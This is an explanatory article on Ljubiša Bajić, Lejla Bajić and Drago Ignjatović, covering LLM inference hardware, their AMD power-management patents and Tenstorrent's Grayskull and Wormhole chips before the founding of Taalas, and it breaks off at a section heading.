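# Ljubiša Bajić and the Founding of Taalas After Tenstorrent

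## What is Taalas, and what does it mean to build a chip for one AI model?

Taalas is a Toronto company that designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Each chip runs a single AI model, which the factory builds into the circuits. According to DatacenterDynamics' *AI startup Taalas comes out of stealth raises 50m for LLM chips*, the engineers Ljubiša Bajić, Lejla Bajić and Drago Ignjatović founded the company in August 2023, after all three had worked at the chip maker AMD and then at the AI chip company Tenstorrent. AMD has owned Taalas since 17 November 2026. The deal was worth about $2.9 billion, part of it conditional, as 박 reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (2026) for the Korean news site iNews24.

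Most AI chips can run many different models. Taalas takes an unusual approach, which its chief executive, Ljubiša Bajić, described as "building the hardware around the model" when AMD (2026) announced the agreement to buy the company.

### How a language model produces text

A language model, such as Meta's Llama or the ones behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation that predicts text. It works on units of text called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The calculation takes in all the tokens so far and scores every token in the model's vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

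Most of the work in each round is multiplication. A model is largely a fixed set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's first chip, is small for a language model, with about eight billion weights (the "8B" in its name).

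The weights come from training. A developer starts with more or less random numbers, runs the calculation over a huge amount of text and compares each predicted token with the one that came next. A training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions, the developer stops and saves the result. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, and it doesn't change the weights.

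Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that training and inference put quite different loads on a computer. Training takes weeks, and the machine can process all the tokens of a text at the same time because the text already exists. Inference has to respond within seconds. The machine can still process the user's question all at once, in a phase engineers call prefill. But it has to write the reply one token at a time, in a second phase called decode, because each token depends on the ones before it.

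The problem arises during decode, when the chip needs the model's weights again for each new token. A conventional model uses all of its weights every time. Newer "mixture of experts" models use only some of theirs, but they also tend to have far more. An ordinary chip has no room for billions of numbers next to its arithmetic circuits, so it fetches them from separate memory, does a very small amount of arithmetic with each, and fetches them again for the next token. Ma and Patterson therefore call decode "memory bound", meaning that its speed depends on how quickly the weights arrive and that faster multiplication would barely help.

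### What a general-purpose accelerator does

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the usual chips for both training and inference. Engineers first built them to draw images, which also requires huge numbers of simple multiplications done in parallel. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Tenstorrent's processors do similar arithmetic but are not designed for graphics. All of these are general-purpose AI accelerators, meaning programmable chips that can load and run many different AI models, though they are poorly suited to ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

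To put a model on such a chip, an operator copies the weights from storage into the memory beside the processor and starts a program that specifies which multiplications to do and in what order. The operator can change models by copying in other weights, so the same GPU can serve Llama in the morning, serve another model in the afternoon and train a model overnight. That flexibility has shaped the hardware's design. Ma and Patterson observed in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference, and that the inference versions had historically been scaled-down training systems.

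This memory is mostly HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. It has to be large enough to hold the model. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which needs at least five Nvidia A100 GPUs just to store its 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 350 gigabytes, and the larger version of the A100 holds 80.

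It also has to be fast. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, and it sets a ceiling on how quickly a model can write. Ma and Patterson list eight HBM stacks for Nvidia's Blackwell B100 GPU and a peak of 1,254 gigabytes per second for each stack of that generation, which comes to roughly 10,000 gigabytes per second. Llama 3.1 8B, at two bytes per weight, fills 16 gigabytes. If the chip has to read all of that for every token, then

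10,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 625 tokens per second

is the most that one user could receive from one such GPU, however fast its arithmetic. Real systems fall short of peak figures. Operators can raise the ceiling by spreading a model over several chips, or by storing each weight with fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation and which can make the model less accurate.

Another remedy is batching. While a weight is on the chip, the chip can use it for many users' texts before moving on to the next weight, so one read can serve thirty-two users. This greatly raises the chip's total output, but it doesn't raise the number of tokens per second that each user sees, and may lower it. A GPU can therefore be economical and still feel slow to each user, which is why the difference between total output and speed per user matters for judging Taalas's claims.

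Newer GPUs have not closed the gap. According to Ma and Patterson, Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at one standard kind of arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

### How a chip gets made, and why it takes years

A chip is a thin piece of silicon with tiny electrical switches, called transistors, on its surface and layers of metal wiring above them. Taalas's first chip, the HC1, has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, the area of a square less than three centimetres wide, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

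The work starts with design. Engineers decide which circuits the chip needs, how much memory it should have and how data will move around it. They write this out in a specialised programming language, and design software turns the code into a detailed plan of transistors and wires. Checking takes up much of the time. A programmer can fix a faulty app the next day, but nobody can rewire a finished chip, so the team simulates the design again and again before letting it go. Then comes tape-out, the sending of the finished design to the factory. (Design teams once sent their files on magnetic tape.)

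The design determines the patterns on the masks, which are plates that work somewhat like stencils. A machine projects a mask's pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The pattern marks where the next steps will remove material, add it or change its electrical properties. After those steps, the factory moves on to the next mask.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Mask Design*, a slide about a device far simpler than any processor, lists six masks in order. The first two shape the parts in and directly on the silicon, and the third opens holes for electrical contacts. The last three form a layer of metal, the vertical connections above it and a second layer of metal. The six masks involved 34 processing stages, which take five to six weeks at a normal pace of one a day or slightly less. A modern processor needs dozens of masks and hundreds of stages, and takes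 months to manufacture.

The order of the masks matters for Taalas. The factory makes the transistors first because they sit at the bottom, then adds the metal layers. Two chips can therefore have identical transistors, made with the same masks, and differ only in some of their wiring.

When the wafers are finished, the manufacturer cuts them into chips, puts each chip in a protective package and tests it. The customer still needs circuit boards and software. In its first public announcement, Taalas (2024) said it planned to tape out a chip in the third quarter of 2024 and have it with early customers in the first quarter of 2025. That schedule allowed roughly half a year for everything after the design, assuming the chip worked. If a chip has a serious fault, the engineers correct the design, pay for new masks and wait for new wafers.

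A chip company spends nearly all of this money before it earns any. It pays its engineers for years, licenses expensive design software and, for an advanced manufacturing process, spends millions of dollars on masks alone. Bajić and two colleagues founded Tenstorrent in 2016. In April 2023, the company had nearly 300 employees and announced that its flagship chips, Grayskull and Wormhole, would go to market later that year (Tenstorrent, 2023). It also did other work in those seven years, so they don't measure how long one chip takes to make, but they show how long an AI chip company may have to operate before its main products reach the market.

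Taalas was much leaner. It brought out its first product with 24 people and $30 million, as Bajić wrote in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, but still took two and a half years. The consultancy Futurum, in *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), argues that AI agents working with chip-design software are sharply reducing the cost of starting a new design. Cheaper design would not shorten the months needed to manufacture the chip, though.

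### Loading a model, or manufacturing one

A model-specific chip has one AI model built into it at the factory and cannot run any other, while a programmable chip loads a model later. Taalas calls its versions "Hardcore Models". *AI inference cast in silicon*, an article on the German technology site heise online, described the process as casting the model into silicon instead of running it as software.

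A GPU moves the weights through the chip as data, while a Taalas chip has them built in, in a kind of read-only memory (mask ROM) whose contents are set by the manufacturing masks. The circuits that do the multiplying sit with the weights, so the chip doesn't need to fetch them from HBM and the ceiling worked out above no longer applies. The chip also has ordinary rewritable memory for data that changes while the model runs, above all the record of the conversation so far.

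A chip built for one model is less flexible than a GPU. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator...* (2026), the HC1 works only with its built-in model, although customers can make limited adjustments to how that model behaves. A business that wanted to move from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 would need to replace its HC1 cards, whereas one that owned GPUs with enough memory could download the new model.

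To put a different model on the chip, Taalas changes two metal layers and leaves the rest of the design alone, The Next Platform reported. The company says that for each further model, it can go from a set of weights to working cards in two months. The first product took two and a half years, but that included inventing the underlying chip, with all its transistors and most of its wiring.

Engineers call both Google's TPU and Taalas's HC1 application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which can obscure how much more specialized the HC1 is. A TPU is built for neural networks in general, and Google can load a new one at any time, whereas the HC1 is built to run only Llama 3.1 8B.

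The fact that weights are fixed during inference does not by itself justify building a chip for one model. Ma and Patterson start from the same fact but propose keeping the weights in stacks of flash memory, the kind of storage found in phones. Flash holds a lot of data but wears out if rewritten too often, so it would suit weights that change only when the operator installs a new model. Taalas gave up the option of installing a new model in order to put weights and arithmetic in the same place.

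### Timeline

- **2016:** Ljubiša Bajić, Ivan Hamer and Miloš Trajković found Tenstorrent.
- **January 2023:** Jim Keller replaces Bajić as Tenstorrent's chief executive, as Hemmadi reported in *Tenstorrent names chip veteran as CEO, hires COO from Google* (2023).
- **August 2023:** Ljubiša Bajić, Lejla Bajić and Drago Ignjatović found Taalas.
- **6 March 2024:** Taalas announces its first funding, $50 million over two rounds.
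- **February 2026:** Taalas launches the HC1 on 19 February and raises $169 million the same month, a sum given in ServerNews' *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-ускорителей Taalas* (2026).
- **6 August 2026:** AMD announces its agreement to buy Taalas.
- **17 November 2026:** AMD completes the purchase.

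## Who are the three founders, and what did they do before Tenstorrent?

The three founders of Taalas, Ljubiša Bajić, Lejla Bajić and Drago Ignjatović, are chip engineers from the former Yugoslavia who made their careers in and around Toronto. Ljubiša and Lejla are married. Ljubiša is the best known, and far more is on record about his work than about that of the other two.

### Origins and education

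People often call Ljubiša Bajić Serbian, but the press coverage doesn't establish where he was born. After AMD completed the purchase, the Serbian news site Nova.rs reported in *Američki gigant AMD za oko 2,9 milijardi dolara kupio kompaniju Taalas* (2026) that the founders were born in Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia. The countries come right after the names of Ljubiša Bajić, Lejla Bajić and Ignjatović, so a reader could match them in order and conclude that Ljubiša was born in Montenegro and Ignjatović in Serbia. A day later, the Serbian daily Kurir listed the same countries in reverse in *Trio iz bivše Jugoslavije napravio firmu u Kanadi* (2026), which would put Ljubiša's birth in Serbia and Ignjatović's in Montenegro. Glas Srpske's *Балкански гени у срцу АИ револуције* (2026) has them in a third order. The writers were probably listing the countries without matching them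 to the founders. Index.hr's *Tvrtka inženjera s Balkana prodana za milijarde. Beograd postaje AI središte* (2026) repeats the list from Nova.rs, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Lejla Bajić probably comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina. She is the only woman among the founders, and the headline of a Macedonian newspaper article, *СРБИН, БОСАНKA И ЦРНОГОРЕЦ ЗЕМАА ТРИ МИЛИЈАРДИ ДОЛАРИ за висока технологија* (Pavlovic Latas, 2026), refers to a Serb, a Bosnian woman and a Montenegrin. This evidence is weak, because the article itself only lists the three countries again and the headline writer may have guessed from her first name. One of the men apparently comes from Serbia and the other from Montenegro, but these reports can't establish which is which.

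"Serbian" may refer to ethnicity rather than birthplace. Many Serbs come from Montenegro or Bosnia, which, like Serbia, were Yugoslav republics when the founders were born. *Ljubiša i Lejla Bajić te Drago Ignjatović* (2026), in the Sarajevo newspaper Oslobođenje, avoids the ambiguity by tracing all three founders to the former Yugoslavia.

The founders' education is undocumented. The Next Platform, which has the fullest account of their careers, starts with the Bajićes' first jobs and with Ignjatović already at AMD. It gives no universities or degrees, and no dates for anyone's move to Canada.

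### ATI and the engineers of Toronto

All three worked at AMD, an American company, without having to leave Toronto. They could do this because AMD bought ATI Technologies, a graphics chip maker in Markham, just outside the city, for $5.4 billion in 2006. According to Real World Tech's *AMD Fusion Architecture and Llano*, AMD wanted to bring processors, graphics and chipsets (the chips that connect a processor to the rest of a computer) together in one company.

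The purchase gave AMD a large group of engineers who knew how to take a complicated chip from idea to product, and it kept them in Ontario. Five years later, the Bajićes still lived in Toronto, and their inventions still belonged to ATI in Markham, by then an AMD subsidiary. Another engineer from Serbia, Andrej Zdravkovic, had already risen there. He studied electrical engineering at Belgrade University, joined ATI in 1998 and became a senior director, he told TechPowerUp.

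### Ljubiša Bajić's first decade in chips

After the dot-com boom, Bajić spent a few years at Teralogic and Oak Technology designing video encoders, which compress video. According to The Next Platform, he then moved to AMD, where he became an architect and senior manager for chips that combined a central processing unit (CPU) with a GPU.

Bajić probably joined ATI before AMD bought it. On 3 March 2006, about four months before the AMD deal, he and James Fry applied for a patent on saving power in graphics chips. The published application, *Dynamically controlled power reduction method and circuit for a graphics processor* (Bajic and Fry, 2007), lists ATI Technologies Inc. as the owner. The length of his career at AMD also suggests this. In *An Interview with Tenstorrent*, Cutress (2021) says Bajić spent a decade at AMD, then a spell at Nvidia, then a couple more years at AMD before he founded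 Tenstorrent in 2016. The decade must therefore have started in about 2003, when AMD did not yet own ATI.

The patent addresses a problem that was new at the time. Graphics chips saved power by shutting down when idle, but Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, which used 3D graphics to draw even the ordinary desktop. A chip that draws all the time can't shut down. It may also draw far more frames than anyone sees, because a screen that refreshes 60 times a second can't show 120 frames per second.

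Bajic and Fry proposed to limit the chip to the number of frames the screen can show, then slow its clock (the pulse that sets the pace of its circuits) until each frame takes up nearly all the time available. The second step seems pointless at first, since a chip at half speed takes twice as long over each frame. The saving comes from the voltage. The power that a working chip uses is roughly

power = C × V² × f

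where C depends on how much of the circuitry is switching, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Slower circuits can run at a lower voltage, and the voltage counts twice. If it drops by 20 percent, the energy for each frame falls to 0.8² = 0.64 of what it was, a saving of 36 percent. The chip keeps measuring how long it sits idle between frames and adjusts the clock to suit. In one version of the design, the idle time stays below a tenth of the interval between screen refreshes, or under two milliseconds on a 60-hertz screen.

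The best documented product from these years is Llano, one of AMD's first chips to put a CPU and a GPU on one piece of silicon. It had four CPU cores, 400 small graphics processors and 1.45 billion transistors. It came out in 2011, about five years after AMD bought ATI to make such chips possible. Foley, Steinman and colleagues (2011) presented the design at Hot Chips, an annual engineering conference, in *AMD's "Llano" Fusion APU*, which lists Bajić as one of seven authors.

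The slides don't show what each of the seven contributed, but Bajić's patents suggest he worked on power. Patent Leaderboard's *Ljubisa Bajic* lists one patent on sharing power among several processors that heat up together, and another on the power used by the "bridge" that connects processors to memory and other devices. His co-inventors on both include people from the Llano talk.

A combined chip needs this kind of management because the CPU and the GPU share one power budget and one cooler. Llano tracked how much power each part was using and let busy parts use what idle ones didn't need. In an example from the talk, each of the four CPU cores has a limit of 10 watts when all are working. When three are idle, they act as a heat sink for the fourth, so its limit doubles to 20 watts and it can draw 16. An idle GPU could help the CPU cores in the same way, and the chip could also shift power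 to the GPU, which had priority.

Llano could also cut power to a core completely. Turning it back on took about 30 microseconds, so the chip monitored activity to determine whether the benefit of shutting the core off would outweigh the lost speed.

### Lejla Bajić

Lejla Bajić started out in software and worked as an engineer at Altera, which made field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. She then became a senior engineer at ATI, and rose to senior manager of systems engineering after AMD took the company over. People in that job generally make sure that a chip works with everything around it, including its circuit board, power supply and software. The Next Platform gives no dates for her earlier jobs, but reports that she left AMD for Tenstorrent in October 2017, more than a year after her husband.

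Her most concrete work from the AMD years is a patent she shares with him. The couple applied for it in July 2011, a month before the Llano talk, and it covers a way for a chip to work out how much power each of its cores is using. Temperature sensors were too coarse for that. Bajic and Bajic (2014), in *Dynamic weight calculation in a digital power estimation and management system*, start from a method that counts how often selected signals inside a core switch on and off, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

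estimated power = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here each a is a signal's activity and each w is that signal's weight. Weights that suit one program may give poor estimates for another, so the Bajićes had the chip correct its own weights. It measures the power it draws, subtracts the power that leaks away even when nothing is switching, and compares the rest with the estimate. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

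If two signals have activities of 1 and 2 and weights of 2 and 3, the estimate is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. If the measured figure is 9, the estimate is 1 too low, and the patent's simplest method raises each weight in proportion to its signal's activity, say to 2.1 and 3.2. The new estimate is 8.5. The chip does this in the background and adopts the new weights only if they are more accurate.

Five years before they became involved with an AI company, the Bajićes were designing hardware to keep a processor from overheating. The hardware learned from its errors, as language models do when developers train them.

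### Nvidia, and AMD again

Ljubiša Bajić left AMD for Nvidia, where he was a senior architect for a year. The published accounts don't name any product he worked on there. He then returned to AMD as a director of integrated-circuit design and stayed for two years. Counting back from 2016 puts him at Nvidia in about 2013 and at AMD again from about 2014.

AMD was in trouble by then. Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer, returned to the company in August 2012 and stayed until September 2015, according to AnandTech's *Jim Keller Becomes CTO at Tenstorrent*. Keller told Cutress that AMD's current and planned products weren't good, so the company cancelled the planned ones and started again. The best-known result was Zen, a CPU design meant to catch up with Intel in one generation.

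Bajić, who says he came back determined to put his energy into "fixing everything in my sight", became one of Keller's allies. While Keller's engineers redesigned the processors, Bajić reworked AMD's approach to power management. He took over a software group that managed power and other system functions. AMD had assembled the group from several teams, and Keller said it "wasn't very functional". According to Keller, Bajić changed the group's responsibilities and made it more effective.

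Keller also credited Bajić with making AMD's GPUs more efficient. Colleagues resisted Bajić's idea, but he worked it out and was right. Keller thought that Raja Koduri, a senior graphics executive, had later told Bajić that much of the improvement in performance per watt came from this work. The praise is second-hand, and Keller was an investor in Bajić's company and its chief technology officer when he gave the interview. But Bajić's patents show that he had been working on GPU power since 2006.

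Colleagues wondered why Bajić was a director rather than a fellow, AMD's title for its most senior technical experts. He told Cutress that he preferred a position with some influence over both engineering and management, because organisational problems got in the way of serious technical work.

### Drago Ignjatović

When Bajić left to start Tenstorrent, Ignjatović took over his job. The Next Platform gives the two men different titles, calling Ignjatović director of ASIC design, but the post appears to be the same. Before that, Ignjatović was a senior design engineer on AMD's GPUs and combined CPU-GPU chips. A design engineer turns an architect's plan into detailed circuits, so he would have been closer than Bajić to the work that leads up to tape-out. He was director for only nine months before he followed Bajić to Tenstorrent.

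Less is documented about Drago Ignjatovic's career before Tenstorrent than about the other two founders' careers. The Next Platform gives no employer before AMD and doesn't name the chips he designed. A patent for an invention from this period lists "Dragoljub Ignjatovic" as an inventor with Bajić and four others. This is probably him, since Drago is a common short form of Dragoljub. Patent Leaderboard's *Steven J. Kommrusch* lists it as an AMD patent. The patent office granted it in 2019, well after both men had left AMD.

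The invention is an adaptive oscillator, a circuit that produces a chip's clock pulses and can change their pace. Such circuits generally handle brief voltage dips, which happen when many parts of a chip become active at once. Transistors slow down during a dip, and a clock that stays at full speed can cause errors. Engineers can prevent this by always running the whole chip a little slower or at a higher voltage. An adaptive clock slows down only during the dip, so the chip needs a smaller safety margin.

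### What they learned at AMD

Keller met many founders of AI chip companies while working at Tesla, and found that some of them didn't understand the whole job, from chip design to software. He told Cutress that Bajić did. Bajić had worked on GPUs that reached the market, had run a software team, and "actually understands the math behind AI", a combination Keller called somewhat rare.

The years on power management were good preparation, because heat and electricity limit AI chips even more than they limited laptops. An engineer who has spent a decade on power knows where a chip wastes it. Llano was useful experience in another way, too. Its CPU cores and GPU shared two channels of ordinary computer memory, which at their top rated speed could deliver

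2 channels × 8 bytes × 1.866 billion transfers per second ≈ 30 gigabytes per second

Llano's graphics units could do 480 billion calculations a second, so they needed about 16 calculations for every byte from memory to stay busy. A language model writing for a single user does about one per byte, if each weight takes up two bytes. Llano was not an AI chip, and graphics programs reuse their data far more than that. But Bajić had already helped design a chip that could easily process data faster than its memory supplied it, which is the problem Taalas later set out to remove.

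Together, the three also had most of the skills a small chip company needs. Ljubiša Bajić could plan a chip and lead the people building it, Ignjatović could turn the plan into circuits, and Lejla Bajić could make the finished chip work in a real machine.

Ljubiša Bajić's earlier patents from ATI and AMD are about power and clocks, and none deals with neural networks. At AMD, he and Ignjatović worked on programmable chips for a mass market, in a company with thousands of employees and established customers. Bajić wanted to build something more radical, and told Cutress that it is difficult to depart far from existing products at a big company. He also had unrelated reasons for moving on, which he didn't specify. By 2016 it was clear to him that machine learning would be a huge job for computers, and he left AMD to design a computer for it.

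## What did they build at Tenstorrent, and how did they come to leave?

At Tenstorrent, the founders of Taalas designed programmable AI chips, each made up of many small processors with their own memory. Ljubiša Bajić ran the company for almost seven years. Jim Keller, his first investor, replaced him as chief executive in January 2023, and within three months Bajić had stopped working there full-time.

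### A basement in Toronto

Bajić started Tenstorrent with two other former AMD engineers, Ivan Hamer and Miloš Trajković. According to VentureBeat's *Tenstorrent reveals Grayskull, an all-in-one system that accelerates AI model training* (2020), Hamer had worked on embedded systems and Trajković on firmware, the software that directly controls hardware. Tenstorrent's slides date the founding to March 2016.

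For the first few months only two of the three founders were involved, working in the basement of Bajić's house. He told Cutress that he was very unsure at first whether the idea would lead anywhere. Keller, who had moved from AMD to Tesla, encouraged him and wrote the cheque that was the company's first funding, ZDNet reported in 2020. The third founder joined at about the same time. Without Keller's money, Bajić said, he would probably have looked for another job.

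Keller also advised him to have software running on the design at every stage. Keller had seen start-ups finish a chip before starting on the software, and only then discover that the two fitted badly. By June 2016, the founders had a box they could take to meetings. Its FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip that Lejla Bajić had worked on at Altera, imitated their design and ran whole neural networks. The box was far from a product, but it showed that the hardware and software worked together.

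Investors led by Eclipse Ventures and Real Ventures put $12.5 million into Tenstorrent in August 2017 and another $20.7 million in February 2020. By then, the company had long since moved out of the basement, first to a cheap office in a part of Toronto that Bajić remembers for its shootings.

The two other future founders of Taalas joined early. Ignjatović came as vice president of hardware engineering after nine months in Ljubiša Bajić's old job at AMD, so probably in late 2016 or early 2017. The Next Platform reported that Lejla Bajić followed in October 2017 and managed systems engineering, as she had at AMD. She became chief operating officer only at Taalas. *Compute Substrate for Software 2.0* (Vasiljevic, Bajic and colleagues, 2021), Tenstorrent's main technical paper, lists both among its many authors. It gives Ignjatović's first name as Dragoljub, which makes it more likely that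 he is the Dragoljub Ignjatovic on AMD's patent for an adaptive clock.

### Why they thought AI needed a new computer

The founders expected AI models to outgrow the chips that ran them. Bajić and Vasiljević (2020), in *Compute substrate for Software 2.0*, a conference talk that preceded the paper, assumed that chips would improve by 50 percent a year, which they considered optimistic. From 2019 to 2026, that would come to

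1.5⁷ ≈ 17 times

Bajić and Vasiljević expected AI models' demand for computation to grow far faster than the performance of individual chips. A customer can make up some of the difference by buying ten thousand chips instead of one, but that is a one-time increase, and demand keeps growing. They concluded that models also had to do less computation for each answer.

Tenstorrent therefore set out to build chips that could connect easily in very large numbers and skip work that a model didn't need.

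### A grid of small computers

A Tenstorrent chip is a grid of nearly independent cores. According to *Accelerating stencils on the Tenstorrent Grayskull RISC-V accelerator* (2024), each core contains circuits for arithmetic, a megabyte of SRAM (fast rewritable memory on the chip), two routers that connect it to the other cores, and five very small processors. The processors use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor can carry out.

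Unlike the processors in many computers, which share one memory, each core on a Tenstorrent chip works from its own SRAM, so data has to travel to the core that needs it. A compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans most of this traffic in advance. It divides the model's layers among groups of cores and cuts the data into small tiles. Each tile travels in a packet whose header identifies the tile and specifies its route.

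*Attention in SRAM on Tenstorrent Grayskull* (2024) follows a tile through one core:

1. The first processor takes the tile from the network and puts it in a queue in SRAM.
2. The second moves it from the queue to the arithmetic circuits.
3. The third has those circuits do the calculation.
4. The fourth puts the result in another queue in SRAM.
5. The fifth sends the result out over the network to the next core.

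All five work at once. While the arithmetic circuits process one tile, the first processor collects the next, so the circuits spend little time idle.

This arrangement makes some simple jobs harder. Suppose a program has to flip a table of 16 numbers over its diagonal, so that rows become columns. With a shared memory, it can read the numbers in a different order. If four cores each hold one corner of the table, the cores with the top-right and bottom-left corners have to swap them, and then every core flips its own piece. Bajić and Vasiljević used this example to explain why the hardware, the compiler and the software running on each core had to be designed together.

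In return, the data stays close to the arithmetic. Each core can read its SRAM at 384 gigabytes per second, according to *Attention in SRAM on Tenstorrent Grayskull*, so a chip with 120 cores has a total of

120 × 384 ≈ 46,000 gigabytes per second

That is more than four times what Nvidia's much later B100 gets from its HBM. "We don't need HBM to go fast," Keller told Cutress.

But 120 cores have only 120 megabytes of SRAM in total. Google's language model BERT, a standard test in 2020, has about 110 million weights, which would just about fit at one byte each. The 16 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 8B would fill the SRAM of 133 such chips. With fewer chips, weights have to come from external memory, which creates the same bottleneck as on a GPU.

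### Jawbridge, Grayskull and Wormhole

The team began with a small test chip, Jawbridge, in 2019. Bajić told Cutress that getting a chip made involves more than 50 steps and that his engineers had never gone through them together, so he wanted them to make their mistakes on a cheap chip.

Grayskull, the first chip meant for sale, had 20 times as many cores. Wormhole had fewer cores than Grayskull but more memory in each, because the engineers had measured how real models used the hardware. The figures below come from Bajić and Vasiljević's slides, VentureBeat and *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (2026).

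| | Jawbridge | Grayskull | Wormhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year, as of the 2020 plan | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Cores | 6 | 120 | up to 80 |
| SRAM | 6 MB | 120 MB | about 120 MB |
| External memory | 1 channel | 8 channels, up to 16 GB | 6 faster channels, 12 GB |
| Built-in network ports | none | none | 16 Ethernet ports, 100 gigabits per second each |

Grayskull could do up to 368 trillion simple operations per second while using 65 watts. ZDNet reported that Linley Gwennap, a chip analyst, found it more efficient at standard AI tasks than any other chip then on the market. It was also cheap to develop. Keller said that about 15 people had built it and that a test chip and two production chips had cost $40 million in total.

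Selling Grayskull took much longer. In April 2020, Bajić expected production to start that autumn. In May 2021, when investors led by Fidelity put in over $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, Tenstorrent (2021) promised the chip for the second half of the year. The company missed that date too, because it still had to develop the software customers would use, a spokesperson told BetaKit. When Bajić gave up full-time work in 2023, neither Grayskull nor Wormhole was on the market yet.

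The delay casts some doubt on Keller's advice about software, because the founders had followed it from the start and software still held up the product. In 2021 he was praising their small software team, which was then on its third rewrite of the code. A programmable chip has to run models its designers have never seen, and a demonstration on a few networks doesn't prove that it can.

### Bajić's case for programmable chips

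Bajić expected neural networks to keep changing, and from 2020 to 2022 he argued publicly for hardware that could adapt to them. This was almost the opposite of what he later built at Taalas. He told Cutress that the small processors in each core "can basically run whatever you want on them". If a network followed a large multiplication with an unusual step, Grayskull could do that step on the same chip.

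He acknowledged that "adding programmability isn't free", but thought the overhead was low. The small processors took up less than 5 percent of each core's area and used a similar share of its power. Keller gave a larger figure for Grayskull's ability to handle both training and inference. He thought an inference-only version would have been 20 to 30 percent more efficient, which he considered too small a gain to justify two separate designs. Neither man was estimating what a designer could save by designing a chip for one fixed model.

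Bajić talked most about skipping computation. An ordinary model does as much work for an easy question as for a hard one. He compared this unfavourably with the brain, where neurons are idle much of the time. In Tenstorrent's *Overclocking AI w/ Ljubisa Bajic and Jim Keller at Future Compute*, he said the bigger models had become so large that the next step was out of reach, and he proposed making the machinery "more intelligent as opposed to just bigger".

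One method was early exit, in which engineers add a test partway through the model's layers to check how confident the model is. If it is confident enough, the chip skips the remaining layers. The model needs about half an hour of extra training to learn where it can stop, Bajić told ZDNet, and Tenstorrent's software could do this automatically.

Another was sparsity, which means that many of the numbers in a calculation are zero, so the chip can skip multiplying by them. Other companies already did this with weights, because an engineer can see which weights are zero before the model runs. Tenstorrent's chips could also skip zeros that appear only during the calculation. If a model needs a tenth of the blocks in a large multiplication, the chip does a tenth of the work. When one such multiplication feeds into another, the savings multiply, for a theoretical maximum of 100 times. This only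 works if the model is designed to leave blocks out.

Bajić and Vasiljević gave results for BERT on a reading test, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage of text:

| How Grayskull ran BERT | Sentences per second |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2,830 |
| With some conditional execution (skipping) | 10,150 |
| With more skipping and lower numerical precision | 23,345 |

The slides list 2,830 as Grayskull's own result without skipping, though ZDNet took it to be the speed of most chips. VentureBeat reported that the top figure was 26 times better than competing products. If so, those products processed about 900 sentences per second, and Grayskull was only about three times as fast with the unmodified model. The rest of the advantage came from changing the model. Bajić told ZDNet, "We sort of make it not quite BERT." The slides label the modified version a work in progress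 and don't show whether its answers were still as good.

Bajić had told ZDNet that most customers wouldn't leave Nvidia for a chip that was only twice as good, and that Tenstorrent was aiming for more than ten times as good. On these figures, a better programmable chip alone didn't reach that target. BERT also reads text without writing any, so the test didn't involve decode, the slow part of inference for today's models.

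His prediction about the models was partly right. The slides mention "mixture of experts" models, which are now common. But GPUs can run them too, so the change didn't give Tenstorrent an exclusive advantage.

Finally, Bajić wanted one architecture to scale from a one-watt chip in a small device to a data centre, so that a model trained on the large system would run with the same shortcuts on the small one. Wormhole's network ports let packets pass from chip to chip much as they pass from core to core. The compiler has to allow for the slower connection between chips, but the programmer can treat a whole cluster as one device. SemiAnalysis' *Tenstorrent Wormhole Analysis* describes a server with 32 Wormhole chips and a rack of eight such servers, with all 256 chips in one grid.

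Other companies' systems had fast connections inside each server and slower ones between servers, so designers tended to choose models small enough to fit in one server. Bajić wanted to remove that limit so that people wouldn't have to shape their models around the hardware.

### Jim Keller moves in

Keller left Intel in June 2020 and joined Tenstorrent as president, chief technology officer (CTO) and board member in January 2021. Bajić remained chief executive. "There is nobody more capable of executing this vision than Jim Keller," he said in the announcement, as AIwire (2021) reported.

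That May, Cutress asked Bajić how it felt to be in charge of Keller, his former boss. Bajić replied that they were partners and that, if anything, he sometimes took direction from Keller. Bajić concentrated on software, while Keller worked on the next chip and met customers. Keller said it would be "absolutely great" if Tenstorrent went public with Bajić as chief executive.

Keller's reputation helped the company get access to customers and investors, but it still had a sales problem. Keller said the biggest cloud companies wouldn't use a chip until they could buy a million, and before that they wanted to see someone else use 100,000. Buyers of 100,000 wanted to see 10,000 in use. He hoped to start with 100 programmers who used the hardware every day.

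Tenstorrent also grew from about 70 employees in 2020 to 280 in January 2023, and it planned to hire another 100 engineers that year. It had opened offices in Belgrade and Bangalore and begun designing a high-performance RISC-V CPU alongside its AI chips.

### From chief executive to adviser

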